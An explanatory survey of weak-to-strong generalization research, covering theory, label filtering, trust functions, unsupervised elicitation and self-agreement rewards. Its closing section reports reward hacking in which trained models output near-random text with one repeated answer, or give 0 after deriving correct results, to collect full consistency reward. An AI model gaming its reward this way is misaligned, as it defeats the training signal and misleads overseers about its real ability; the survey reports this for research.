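### When similar examples expose a wrong label

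The misfit inequality requires a student that can't represent the teacher's mistakes. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) develops a theory for classification in which the student can represent those mistakes, but copying them carries a penalty. The teacher can be a crude rule, such as one that labels a film review positive if it contains "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise leaves it unlabelled. The paper studies two effects: pseudolabel correction, in which the student corrects wrong labels, and coverage expansion, in which it learns to label examples the teacher left unlabelled.

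The theory gives each example a neighbourhood, such as all fluent paraphrases of a review. Suppose six reviews are all positive, but the teacher labels only A, B, C and D correctly and labels X and Y negative. A and B are paraphrases of X, and C and D are paraphrases of Y. The reviews form two separate groups of three in a graph with lines between neighbours. A student has three main options in the group of A, B and X.

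| Student's answers | Weak labels contradicted | True mistakes | Same answer for neighbours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive for all three | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Negative for all three | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| Copies every label | 0 | 1 | No |

If the student gives paraphrases the same answer, it can match the wrong label on X only by getting A and B wrong too. That contradicts two weak labels, while the correct answer contradicts only one, so the correct answer fits the weak labels best. If X had no correctly labelled paraphrases, the student could copy the mistake without fitting the weak labels any worse.

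The formal condition, called expansion, applies to any set of correctly labelled examples that the student answers correctly and whose neighbours it gives the same answer. The share of mislabelled examples with a neighbour in the set must be more than c times the share of correctly labelled examples that the set contains. In the example, the set {A, B} contains half of the correctly labelled reviews and neighbours one of the two mislabelled ones, so the ratio is 1. Every other set chosen from A to D has a ratio of at least 1, so the condition holds for any c below 1. If X had no neighbours, the ratio for {A, B} would be 0.

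Even without expansion, the student's true error is at most its error on the weak labels plus the teacher's error. Under expansion, the bound multiplies the teacher's error by a factor below one, which falls as c rises. This bound also grows when the student gives neighbouring examples different predictions. It applies separately to each class and requires the teacher to be right on more than half of the examples it labels in that class.

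A similar argument covers examples the teacher did not label. Suppose one of them is another paraphrase of reviews A and B. A student that is right about A and B and gives neighbours the same label will also be right about this third review. The full theorem requires the unlabelled examples to have enough neighbours among both the correctly and the wrongly labelled ones. This condition allows a tighter bound.

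Earlier theories of this kind assumed that most examples get the same answer as all their neighbours. Hunter Lang and colleagues assume only that the student gives most examples the same answer as most of their neighbours. This weaker assumption requires a stricter expansion condition, which can't depend on a few rare links between examples.

The most important result for large language models may be that a large student that can memorize its teacher's labels gets no guarantee, unless something in its training rules out functions that reproduce every weak label. If the student's function class contains such a function, the expansion condition fails, because the function gives different answers to neighbouring inputs when one has a right label and the other has a wrong one.

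Hunter Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews with the rule based on "incredible" and "horrible". Their student was a linear classifier on a pretrained text model, and they produced the neighbours with a paraphrasing model and GPT-4. The table covers only reviews that the rule labelled and gives the worst of five runs for each of the student's measurements.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
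|---|---|---|
| Measured expansion | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Teacher's error | 11% | 33% |
| Student's disagreement with the weak labels | 12% | 29% |
| Predicted maximum error | 5% | 37% |
| Student's actual error | 4% | 35% |

The student corrected the teacher on negative reviews, where expansion was high, but not on positive ones. The formula for the gain gives a rough win share of 79% for negative reviews and 47% for positive ones, yet the student disagreed with the teacher more than twice as often on the positive ones. On positive reviews that contained neither word, the student's error was 29%, below the predicted maximum of 33%.

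This is useful evidence that the theory can distinguish cases where correction works from cases where it doesn't. But measuring expansion requires knowing which labels are wrong, so someone without ground truth couldn't run this test. Finding the set of examples with the lowest expansion is also computationally intractable, so the researchers estimated it by trying many trained students.

### Limits on what weak labels can teach

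Training on weak labels reduces the very disagreement that the student needs in order to improve. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this tension into a bound for classification. With errors and disagreement measured by KL divergence, they proved that

|student's error − teacher's error| ≤ C × √disagreement,

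where C is a positive constant. This needs neither a convex class nor a student that contains the truth. It requires only that the models never give any class a probability of exactly zero.

If further training cuts the disagreement to a quarter, the largest possible gain falls by half. A student that fits its teacher closely can't be much better than the teacher, however much it knew beforehand. But the same limit applies to losses, so a method that increases disagreement increases both the largest possible gain and the largest possible loss. The exact formula for two classes also allows equally large gains and losses, because D(2q − 1) can be anywhere between −D and D.

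Yao, Yang and colleagues found a similar limit for calibration, which matters to any method that relies on the student's confidence. A student that closely imitates a badly calibrated teacher must be badly calibrated too, but this limit weakens quickly as the two models disagree more. With a disagreement of 0.1 on a two-class task, the student's average gap between confidence and accuracy can differ from the teacher's by up to 31 percentage points. In tests with GPT-2 and Pythia models, larger students tended to be worse calibrated, so a larger student's confidence is not necessarily a better guide to whether it is right.

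In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) studied whether weak supervision can lead to the right answer with enough data. They assume that a language model contains several hidden concepts, such as different personas, and chooses between them when it answers. The aligned model would use the same concepts as the base model but in different proportions. The weak teacher's labels carry information about the right proportions, but the teacher expresses each concept imperfectly.

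In this setting, two common approaches never reach the target:

- **Weak training** fits the student to the teacher's labels, possibly combined with the student's original data. The base model has the wrong proportions and the teacher expresses the concepts badly, and mixing two biased sources generally gives another biased result.
- **Label refinement** shows the student some weakly labelled examples and has it write new labels. The student infers which concept the examples illustrate, but usually leaves some probability on the wrong ones. If it gives the wrong persona a probability of 10%, about 10% of its new labels come from that persona, and relabelling more questions repeats the bias instead of averaging it out.

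This is compatible with the misfit inequality, which guarantees an improvement but not a perfect student. In the plane example, the student at (2, 0) also stayed one unit from its target, no matter how many weak labels it had.

Somerstep and colleagues show that a better procedure exists in principle. It separates the concepts in both models' outputs, matches them, and combines the student's version of each concept with the teacher's proportions. They assume that the concepts follow known types of distribution and that each of the teacher's concepts stays closer to its own original version than to any other concept's. They describe the procedure as idealized and possibly impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

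One experiment tested a simplified version on a task where GPT-4o-mini had to learn a persona from four weaker models. Training on the weak models' responses lowered its accuracy. Refinement preserved accuracy but only partly transferred the persona. The third method grouped GPT-4o-mini's responses into clusters and fine-tuned it on the cluster most similar to the weak models' responses. This transferred the persona without reducing accuracy, and those responses were needed only to identify the right cluster.

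The theorems do not cover the confidence loss, but the setting shows a risk in using it. A student may confidently contradict a weak label because it is answering in the wrong persona, not because its answer is more accurate than the teacher's. The loss would then reinforce that answer and preserve the behaviour that the labels were meant to change.

### What pretraining adds

None of these results explains how the student acquired a suitable class, a good representation or consistent answers. Two papers from May 2026 model this by analyzing how the student changes during gradient training.

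In the model of Yao, Wang and colleagues, the correct label depends on the input only through its position along one hidden direction. The teacher's direction is partly right, and the student has to find the true one. They represent pretraining as principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which unlabelled data vary most.

In this model, a student that starts from a random direction fails even with correct labels. A random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to the true one. The result also assumes that the target has no overall linear or quadratic trend and that the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. Under these conditions, the training signal is too weak to overcome the noise.

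Pretraining helps if the main pattern in the unlabelled data is strong enough to detect and close enough to the true direction. The student then starts in a region where training on the weak labels moves it towards the true direction, despite their bias. The main theorem bounds the student's expected squared distance from the true direction. The bound starts at a value set by the edge of the region and falls towards a floor. The floor depends on the learning rate and the teacher's bias, and doubling the bias quadruples the bias's contribution to it.

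The theorem guarantees a region of only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees around the true direction for three example functions, although the region extended to about 50 degrees in simulations. The theorem also bounds the student's distance from the truth without comparing it with the teacher's, so it does not by itself prove that the student is more accurate than the teacher. In the simulations, well-initialized students did become more accurate than the teacher, but with prolonged training their accuracy slowly fell back towards the teacher's. The student in this model can represent the teacher exactly, so it keeps its advantage only until it has finished learning the teacher's mistakes.

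This accounts for two patterns in the language model experiments. Students from early in pretraining fail, and accuracy rises and then falls during training on weak labels. Principal component analysis is a very simple stand-in for language model pretraining, as Yao, Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so the theory offers a possible mechanism but can't predict when a particular model will be ready.

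*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) studies a student with less specific information, a two-layer network that encodes which small group of dimensions is relevant to a task but not which direction within that group is correct. The student generates inputs that lie mostly in those dimensions, and a specialized teacher scores them. The student then trains on a transformed version of the scores.

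They prove that many of the student's neurons come to point in the correct direction, using a number of examples that depends on the size s of the small group and not on the full number of dimensions d. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that number is s^1.5, or about 1,400 in their simulation, where s was 128 and d was 1,024. Without the focus on the small group, training on correct labels for random inputs would need roughly 100 million examples.

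The theorem therefore offers an explanation of salience, in which the weak labels select a direction within knowledge the student already has. Extra language-model training on conversations helped reward models in the experiments of Burns and colleagues, and Awano and Suzuki use the same idea to interpret this result, suggesting that the training may have concentrated the student's knowledge on the relevant task.

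The result requires a teacher that is already quite accurate, and the student's guaranteed precision is no better than the teacher's. Awano and Suzuki say the student surpasses the teacher because it learns the task while keeping its knowledge of other tasks, which the specialized teacher never had. In their simulation, ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels overwrote a related skill. But that comparison also changes the inputs and how the labels are transformed, so it doesn't show that weak labels alone preserve knowledge better. The theorem explains how a student can find the right concept from a teacher's labels, but it doesn't establish whether the student is right when it contradicts them.

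## Experiments on whom to believe, example by example

Settling a single disagreement requires evidence about that example. Suppose the teacher labels a yes-or-no question "no", the student answers "yes", and the teacher is right with probability r. There are four ways to use this question in the student's training.

| Training label | Chance that the label is right | Effect on the student |
|---|---|---|
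| The teacher's answer | r | Pulls the student towards agreement, so D falls |
| The student's answer | 1 − r | Preserves the disagreement |
| None, because the method drops the question | – | The student's answer depends on what it learns from other questions |
| A mixture of the two answers | – | Moves the student part of the way |

If r were known, the best mixture would give "yes" a probability of 1 − r, because that target has the lowest expected cross-entropy against the truth. The confidence loss uses the same weight α for every disagreement, as if r never varied.

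Averaged over all disagreements, 1 − r is the student's win share q. A method can do better than this average if it has a signal that separates disagreements where the student is right from those where it is wrong. Suppose student and teacher disagree on 20 of 100 questions and the student is right on 10 of them, so neither model is better overall. A signal splits the 20 into two groups of 10, and the student is right on 8 in the first group and 2 in the second. If the method keeps the student's answers in the first group and the teacher's in the second, its labels differ from the teacher's on 10 questions, with a q of 0.8, and are 6 points more accurate than the teacher's.

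### The teacher's confidence

The simplest evidence about r is the teacher's confidence. Burns and colleagues trained students on only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the teacher was most confident. The weak labels were well calibrated, so the confident ones were right more often. But on both language tasks and chess, the filter helped only when the labels were very poor, and it stopped helping once label accuracy reached about 70% to 80%.

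One likely reason is that a weak teacher is most confident on easy questions. Burns and colleagues separately tested training on easy questions, using only correct labels. On the language tasks, including harder questions generally raised the student's accuracy, even with the same number of examples. In chess, models trained on easy puzzles improved on average, but on hard puzzles they did no better than models without fine-tuning. Filtering by confidence therefore removes hard questions along with wrong labels, so it is worthwhile only if there are many wrong labels to remove.

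Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, measured this trade-off on mathematics problems. Their teacher answered each question ten times, writing out its reasoning. They used the most common final answer as the label and the share of attempts that gave it as the teacher's confidence. Label accuracy rose steadily as they raised the confidence required to keep a question. But on MATH, a set of competition problems graded from 1 to 5, the average difficulty of the remaining questions fell from 3.48 with no filter to 2.66 when all ten attempts had to agree. The share of counting and probability problems fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. As the threshold rose, the student's score first improved and then declined.

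### Letting the student answer the discarded questions

Shi and colleagues recover some of the hard questions by adding a second stage:

1. They train the student on the questions where the teacher's attempts mostly agree.
2. The trained student answers the discarded questions several times, and they keep the answers it gives consistently.
3. They train a fresh copy of the student on both sets.

So the method uses the teacher's labels where the teacher is consistent, uses the student's answers where only the student is consistent, and drops the remaining questions. It uses the student's answers only where the teacher's labels are least reliable, which is where q should be highest.

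The experiments tested this on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The weak teacher was Llama 3 8B for Llama 3 70B, and Deepseek 7B for Deepseek 67B. The table gives accuracy, with PGR in brackets.

| Student and task | All weak labels | Filtered weak labels | Filtered labels plus the student's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | 75.2% (0.07) | 80.3% (0.99) | 81.5% (1.21) |
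| Llama, MATH | 27.2% (0.36) | 34.4% (1.13) | 35.2% (1.21) |
| Deepseek, GSM8K | 62.4% (0.51) | 71.1% (0.83) | 72.9% (0.90) |
| Deepseek, MATH | 16.8% (0.66) | 21.2% (1.20) | 21.8% (1.27) |

Most of the gain comes from filtering the teacher's labels, and the student's answers that pass the consistency check add another 0.6 to 1.8 points. On GSM8K, adding all of the Llama student's answers without the check gave scores up to 1.2 points lower than using none of them.

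The Llama teacher was about 75% accurate on GSM8K, in the range where Burns and colleagues found that filtering no longer helped. But their filter was much stricter, keeping at most a fifth of the examples. The kind of label may also matter, because a wrong label here is a written solution with faulty reasoning, which the student is trained to imitate.

The high PGRs partly reflect small gaps and a small test. The MATH results come from 500 questions, and on the full set of 5,000 the PGR of the best Deepseek setting in the table drops from 1.27 to 1.07. PGR also depends on the first-stage threshold. On the full set, it was 0.99 at a threshold of 30%, 0.76 at 40% and 0.70 at 50%. Shi and colleagues found that the best threshold varied considerably between tasks, and they left automatic selection for future work. A user without correct labels would have no obvious reason to choose 30%.

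### The student's estimate of what it knows

In their selective method, Lang and colleagues look for evidence in the student instead. They train the student to predict P(IK), short for "I know", which is the probability that it knows the answer to a question. This requires questions with known correct answers, which they take from ARC, a set of school science questions. The student answers each one, and a new output layer learns to predict whether that answer was right. The student trains on its main task at the same time.

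If P(IK) is above 0.8 for a question in the main task, the method ignores the weak label and trains the student on its own answer. Otherwise the training label is

0.9 × weak label + 0.1 × the average label of similar questions in the batch.

This smoothing rarely changes which answer the label favours. Even if every similar question has a label of 1, the weak label must be above 0.44 for the smoothed label to exceed 0.5. The important decision is therefore whether P(IK) passes the threshold. Unlike the confidence loss, this method protects an answer only if there is separate evidence that the student knows it.

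The selective method beat the confidence loss in all six comparisons with a 14-billion-parameter student.

| Task | Teacher | PGR, confidence loss | PGR, selective method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | GPT-2 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| SciQ | Qwen-1.8B | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| BoolQ | GPT-2 | −0.11 | 0.15 |
| BoolQ | Qwen-1.8B | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| CosmosQA | GPT-2 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| CosmosQA | Qwen-1.8B | 0.21 | 0.45 |

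The comparison is not quite fair, because only the selective method uses correct labels from ARC. As a check, Lang and colleagues used the Qwen teacher to train a student that learned to predict P(IK) but kept the ordinary weak labels throughout. Its average PGR over the three tasks was 0.42, compared with 0.28 for plain training and 0.52 for the full method, so about 60% of the improvement appeared without selecting labels. Learning from correct science answers apparently made the student better at the other tasks too.

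P(IK) also has to work on questions unlike those it was trained on. Lang and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the chance that a question the student gets right has a higher P(IK) than one it gets wrong. A useless score gives 50%. After training on ARC, AUROC was 89% on SciQ, about 80% on BoolQ and CosmosQA, and 64% on a set of commonsense puzzles. On GSM8K it was 48%, slightly worse than chance, and even training on GSM8K itself raised it only to 69%. A P(IK) learned from science questions would therefore not help decide when to overrule the teacher on mathematics.

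### The teacher's internal state

EleutherAI filtered weak labels with a probe on the student's activations and saw no improvement. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead filter them with a small network, called a trust function, which takes the teacher's activations as input and is trained on correct labels.

1. The teacher answers questions from a source dataset that has correct answers.
2. The network takes the teacher's last-layer activations at the final token of each answer and learns to predict whether the answer was right.
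3. The teacher labels the target dataset, and the network gives each label a trust score.
4. The student trains on the labels with the highest scores and never sees the others.

The student does not influence this choice. Filtering changes D and q indirectly, by leaving fewer of the teacher's mistakes in the training set for the student to copy.

Activations at the end of the answer are much more informative than those at the end of the question. In a chess test, the trust function's AUC (the same measure as AUROC) was 0.96 with the end-of-answer activations and 0.74 with the end-of-question ones. Training the network does not require a huge amount of labelled data, since 1,000 puzzles gave an AUC of 0.84.

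The multiple-choice experiments used MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, as the source dataset and five other benchmarks as targets. The table shows the average results when Qwen3-0.6B, which scored 52.6%, taught Qwen3-14B.

| Labels used to train the student | Accuracy | Recovery | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 0% | 0.78 |
| Random weak labels | 86.0% | 86.8% | 0.97 |
| Weak labels with the highest teacher confidence | 85.7% | 82.9% | 0.96 |
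| Weak labels with the highest trust scores | 87.1% | 101.3% | 1.00 |
| Correct labels | 87.0% | 100% | 1.00 |

Recovery measures gains from the untrained student's score, while PGR measures them from the teacher's, which was almost 27 points lower here. That makes recovery more revealing in this case, but it also magnifies small differences. The trust function beats random weak labels by 14.5 percentage points of recovery, but by only 1.1 points of accuracy. Its tiny lead over correct labels is not statistically significant.

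Some of the scores are suspiciously good, possibly because the training and test data overlap. On OpenBookQA, the Qwen teacher was right only 38.6% of the time, yet the trust function separated its right and wrong answers perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00. The AUCs on the two ARC benchmarks were almost as high, while those on SciQ and SocialIQA were 0.85 and 0.76. Uzunoğlu and colleagues describe about 100,000 MMLU training questions, but MMLU itself has only about 16,000. The larger training set distributed with it includes questions from ARC and OpenBookQA, so the trust function may have been trained on correct answers to questions it later scored.

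SciQ and SocialIQA are therefore the safer tests. Trust filtering had a modest advantage over random weak labels there for all eight students, ranging from 0.2 to 2.5 points and averaging about 1.3.

A mathematics experiment gives stronger evidence. Earlier research had found that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even when training rewards them for arbitrary answers, so Uzunoğlu and colleagues repeated their test with a Llama student and a Gemma teacher. The student scored 45.8% on MATH problems before training. Training on randomly chosen weak labels lowered its score to 43.0%, and training on the teacher's most confident labels lowered it to 41.3%. Training on labels with high trust scores raised it to 51.1%, close to the 51.7% from correct labels.

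### Successive teachers in chess

The chess experiments used a much weaker teacher, Qwen3-0.6B, which solved only 6.9% of the test puzzles even after some training on correct solutions. The trust function, trained on other puzzles from the same collection, still selected 50,000 labels that were about 95% correct. At the teacher's success rate, that takes a pool of very roughly 700,000 puzzles, so this kind of filtering is practical only where unlabelled questions are plentiful.

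The 14-billion-parameter student solved 44.1% of puzzles after training on the trusted labels, compared with 38.1% for random weak labels and 39.9% for correct labels on randomly chosen puzzles. To find out how weak labels could beat correct ones, Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the trusted puzzles and replaced the teacher's moves with the official solutions. The student then scored 43.6%, so most of the advantage over ordinary ground-truth training came from the choice of puzzles. The rest may come from moves that the dataset marks as wrong but a chess engine rates as good or better.

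Uzunoğlu and colleagues then built a chain in which each student became the teacher of a larger one. Burns and colleagues had tried a similar chain on chess without filtering. With trust filtering at each step, the final 14-billion-parameter student solved 48.2% of the puzzles, compared with 39.1% for a chain without filtering. Training the largest student directly on trusted labels from the 8-billion-parameter model gave 46.1%, so a single step from a good teacher produced most of the improvement over the unfiltered chain.

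### Where the correct labels went

Trust functions still need ground truth, but most of it can come from a related task. This is useful when, for example, someone has correct answers to ordinary mathematics problems and needs to supervise harder ones. But the transfer fails when the task format changes. A trust function trained on chess had an AUC of 0.556 on multiple-choice questions, barely better than chance. A signal learned from about a million next-word predictions, which was meant to be general, also failed to transfer reliably.

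The experiments also used correct labels from the target tasks. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, the number of labels kept was the number the teacher had got right, up to 2,000. Correct labels did not determine which examples to keep, but a user without them would need another way to decide how many to keep.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues propose setting it with a small sample of correct labels from the target task. For each possible trust threshold, they measure the share of wrong labels among the n sampled examples above it and add a safety margin:

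estimated maximum error rate = observed error rate + √(log(1/δ) / 2n),

where δ is the accepted chance that the true rate is higher. They then choose the lowest threshold whose estimated maximum is within a chosen limit. With 3,000 labelled chess puzzles, a limit of 10% and δ = 0.1, this kept 16.1% of the pool, and the actual error rate stayed below the limit. The formula's guarantee applies to a threshold fixed in advance, though, and they searched through thousands. After a strict correction for that search, no threshold met the limit.

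Human teachers are a more basic problem, because a trust function needs the teacher's activations and a person has none to record. A version for human labels would have to use other evidence, such as the answer itself or how often several people agree. Uzunoğlu and colleagues list noisy human labels as future work.

### How alike the two models' mistakes are

The methods so far judge individual labels. Goel and colleagues asked whether a comparison of the two models before training can predict how much the student will gain on a whole task. Their measure, called CAPA, corrects for the fact that two accurate models agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated:

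κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

On a two-class task with hard answers, observed agreement is 1 − D, where D is the share of questions on which the models disagree. Chance agreement is the rate expected if the models erred independently. For accuracies a and b, it is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), or 0.68 when both models are 80% accurate. If two such models disagree on 32% of questions, κ is 0 and their mistakes overlap no more than they would by chance. If they disagree on only 16%, κ is 0.5. The full measure uses the models' probabilities, and with more than two options it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

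In weak-to-strong experiments by Goel and colleagues, students gained more when their mistakes were less like the teacher's, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this reflects accuracy, because a teacher that is far more accurate than the untrained student both differs from it more and has more to teach. Controlling for the accuracy gap weakened the correlation to −0.35, which corresponds to about 12% of the remaining variation, so similarity by itself predicted gain only weakly in these experiments.

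The result also comes from a favourable set of teachers. Goel and colleagues measured gain relative to the student's accuracy before weak-to-strong training, and they excluded three weaker teachers whose labels had made students worse on some tasks. The remaining teachers were on average 4 points more accurate than the students were before this training. A superhuman student would often start out more accurate than its teacher, and a disagreement between them would then be more likely to be the teacher's mistake.

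How the student handles these differences depends on whether it has trained on the question. On its training questions, the student was right about 59% of the time where only the teacher had been right, and 56% where only a copy of the student trained on ground truth had been right. On new questions, the figures were 42% and 72%. The student thus adopted many of the teacher's answers during training but fell back on its own knowledge for new questions. The 42% is well above the student's roughly 12% accuracy on questions both other models got wrong, so random variation between training runs probably explains only part of it.

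Computing κ takes fewer correct labels than judging each disagreement. Observed agreement can be computed without any, and chance agreement requires only an estimate of each model's average performance, for which a modest labelled sample may be enough. But κ does not indicate which model is right on a given question, and the correlation does not establish that making two models less alike would help.

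*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a theory of how to choose between several teachers, likewise makes a teacher's worth depend on the student. A very accurate teacher may add little if the student can already work out the same things, while a less accurate one may supply what the student is missing. The theory treats finding the most valuable teacher and having enough correct labels to act on that knowledge as separate problems. In the theory, weak teachers beat any method that uses only correct labels when those labels are few relative to the complexity of the task and the best combination of teachers captures most of what there is to learn.

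## Experiments with no teacher labels, and datasets built to break them

Every method so far gives the teacher's labels some influence on the student. Setting α to 1 in the confidence loss would remove that influence, and the student would train only on its own hardened predictions. Unsupervised elicitation is the general problem of getting a pretrained model to apply what it knows to a task without labels from any teacher. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization that ignores the weak labels.

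Training without teacher labels is a hard test of the reasoning behind the confidence loss, because correct answers can come only from the student's own knowledge. A student could be completely confident while answering "yes" to every question, so most of these methods also require its answers to be consistent with each other.

### Two statements, one of them true

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced Contrast-Consistent Search a year before the first weak-to-strong experiments. The method trains a small probe on a language model's activations. It turns each yes-or-no question into two statements. For "Are cats mammals?", one statement gives the answer "Yes" and the other gives the answer "No", so exactly one of them is true. The probe gives the two statements probabilities p₁ and p₂ of being true, and training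 minimizes

loss = (p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)².

The first term rewards consistency, since the two probabilities should add up to 1. The second rewards confidence, since one of the probabilities should be near zero.

| "Yes" statement | "No" statement | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
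| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows show why the method needs both terms. With consistency alone, the probe could assign 0.5 to every statement, and with confidence alone it could label every statement false. The last two rows give opposite answers but have the same loss, so the probe sorts statements into two groups without determining which group is true. Burns, Ye and colleagues used the correct labels to pick the better reading in their tests, though they also describe a way to choose without labels in principle.

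A probe could also reach zero loss by classifying every "Yes" statement as true and every "No" statement as false. To prevent this, the method subtracts the average activation of all "Yes" statements from each of them, and does the same for the "No" statements. A linear probe's raw scores then have the same average in both groups, so they can't be positive for every "Yes" statement and negative for every "No" statement.

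If "Yes" is the right answer to every training question, the statements ending in "Yes" are always the true ones, so the subtraction removes the average effect of truth along with that of the ending. Burns, Ye and colleagues balanced the labels in their datasets. The batch threshold in the confidence loss also assumes balanced labels.

Over ten datasets and five models, the probes averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers averaged 67.2% after an adjustment that made them give both answers equally often, and probes trained on correct labels averaged 83.7%. In another test, the prompt began with several wrongly answered questions. The UnifiedQA model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the knowledge was still in the activations when the model's answers got worse. This evidence comes mainly from one model, because the misleading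 examples didn't affect most of the others.

### Labels that predict each other

Wen and colleagues replaced the probe with a search over labels. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, looks for a set of labels that a pretrained model finds easy to predict from one another, then fine-tunes the model on them. The score of a set of labels is

score = a × (sum of log P(each label, given its question and all the other labelled examples)) − number of contradictions,

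where a sets the balance between the two parts. Wen and colleagues call the first part mutual predictability. It is high if the labels all follow one idea that the model recognizes. The second part counts violations of simple logical rules, for example that two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be right.

Four claims illustrate this: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests. The logical rule requires exactly one true claim in each pair, which leaves four possible sets of labels. Two of these sets apply different ideas to the two pairs, so their labels predict each other poorly. The other two are exact opposites, and the model favors the one that fits its understanding of "harmless". The wording of the task therefore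 determines which claim in each pair is labeled true, whereas Contrast-Consistent Search leaves this undetermined.

There are far too many possible sets to try them all, so the method builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example and assigns the label that the model finds most probable, given all the current labels.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, it tries the consistent combinations for that pair and keeps the one with the highest score.
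4. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it keeps the change only with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on.

The search can return to examples it has already labelled, so it can correct early mistakes. When all of the first labels were wrong, accuracy dropped only moderately. But when the search began with every example labelled, at random or with the model's direct answers, it often got stuck with poor labels.

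The main tests used Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K (grade-school maths) and 70 billion for TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and Alpaca (which of two responses is more helpful and harmless). A fourth task was to work out which of two blog posts a man had written.

| Task | Contrast-Consistent Search | Fine-tuned on GPT-4o's labels | Internal Coherence Maximization | Fine-tuned on reference labels |
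|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 78.1% (true) |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 92.0% (true) |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 65.5% (human) |
| Author's gender | – | 77.0% | 79.7% | 80.5% (true) |

The method came within about a point of training on true labels on three tasks, and on Alpaca it beat training on labels from single human annotators. The gender task is closest to having a weak human teacher. People answered only 60% of the test questions correctly, and their labels for the training examples were 53.8% accurate, so those labels would have given a model very little to learn from.

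Wen and colleagues also tested whether the models were simply robust to wrong labels. They randomly flipped true labels until their accuracy matched that of the generated labels, and the generated labels gave substantially better results. In the weak-to-strong experiments, random mistakes did much less harm than a teacher's mistakes, but the mistakes in these generated labels were the model's own. Wen and colleagues suspect that the generated labels fit the model's understanding of the task better, which would make them less confusing to learn from. If so, training on them is unlikely to correct errors in that understanding.

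The logical rules mattered more on Alpaca than on TruthfulQA. Without them, the search almost always gave every Alpaca example the same label. This rarely happened on TruthfulQA, where the results were only moderately worse.

The method fails when the concept is not salient to the model. Wen and colleagues invented a person who likes poems about the sun, and built pairs of poems in which only the preferred one contained the word "sun". They told the model only to judge which poem was better. Its labels were no better than guesses, because nothing in the task indicated that the sun mattered. A weak teacher would have done better, since even labels that were right 70% of the time would have shown a pattern. A method that ignores the teacher loses that information about what people want.

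Wen and colleagues also used a faster version of the method and 5,000 unlabelled pairs of responses to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The resulting assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with a reward model built on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding. The reward model, however, was less accurate on average than the one trained on human labels. On two difficult test sets, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. Good labels can therefore add something that the model doesn't bring out by itself.

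In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of why such methods can work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability under a model. Internal Coherence Maximization uses a close variant that predicts each answer from all the others instead of only the earlier ones. Coherent answers have a short description under the model, so favouring them is a form of regularization that favours answers that follow a few common patterns over answers that have to be memorized one by one. Qiu and colleagues prove a lower bound on accuracy when this preference supplements some true labels. The bound is highest when the model's probabilities are closest to the process that produces the true answers, which is their argument for starting from a pretrained model. But the bound weakens with fewer true labels and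 guarantees nothing without any, and they only conjecture that coherence alone can do as well. When they tested a one-billion-parameter model on GSM8K questions, accuracy averaged 24.9% at the start and 35.6% after 40 rounds. The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but finding that round requires true answers.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

A model's agreement with itself can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Usually, for maths problems, the model writes solutions, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training reinforces the solutions that match. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) replaced the known answer with the most common final answer among the model's 32 attempts at each problem, and gave a reward of 1 to every attempt that reached it.

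They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems and tested it on separate competition problems. On two of the sets, voting did about as well as training on true answers. On the third, DAPO, which has about 17,000 problems, accuracy at first rose just as quickly as with true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the final performance reached with true answers, then fell sharply. By the end, the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This earns the highest possible reward because all the attempts at a problem agree.

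*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a smaller model trained on science questions with the same kind of reward. After 846 steps, the model still worked out the correct result of 68.4 grams for a chemistry problem, but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a physics problem after deriving the right formula. Both attempts earned the full reward. The model could still solve these problems, but training had taught it not to give the solution as its answer.

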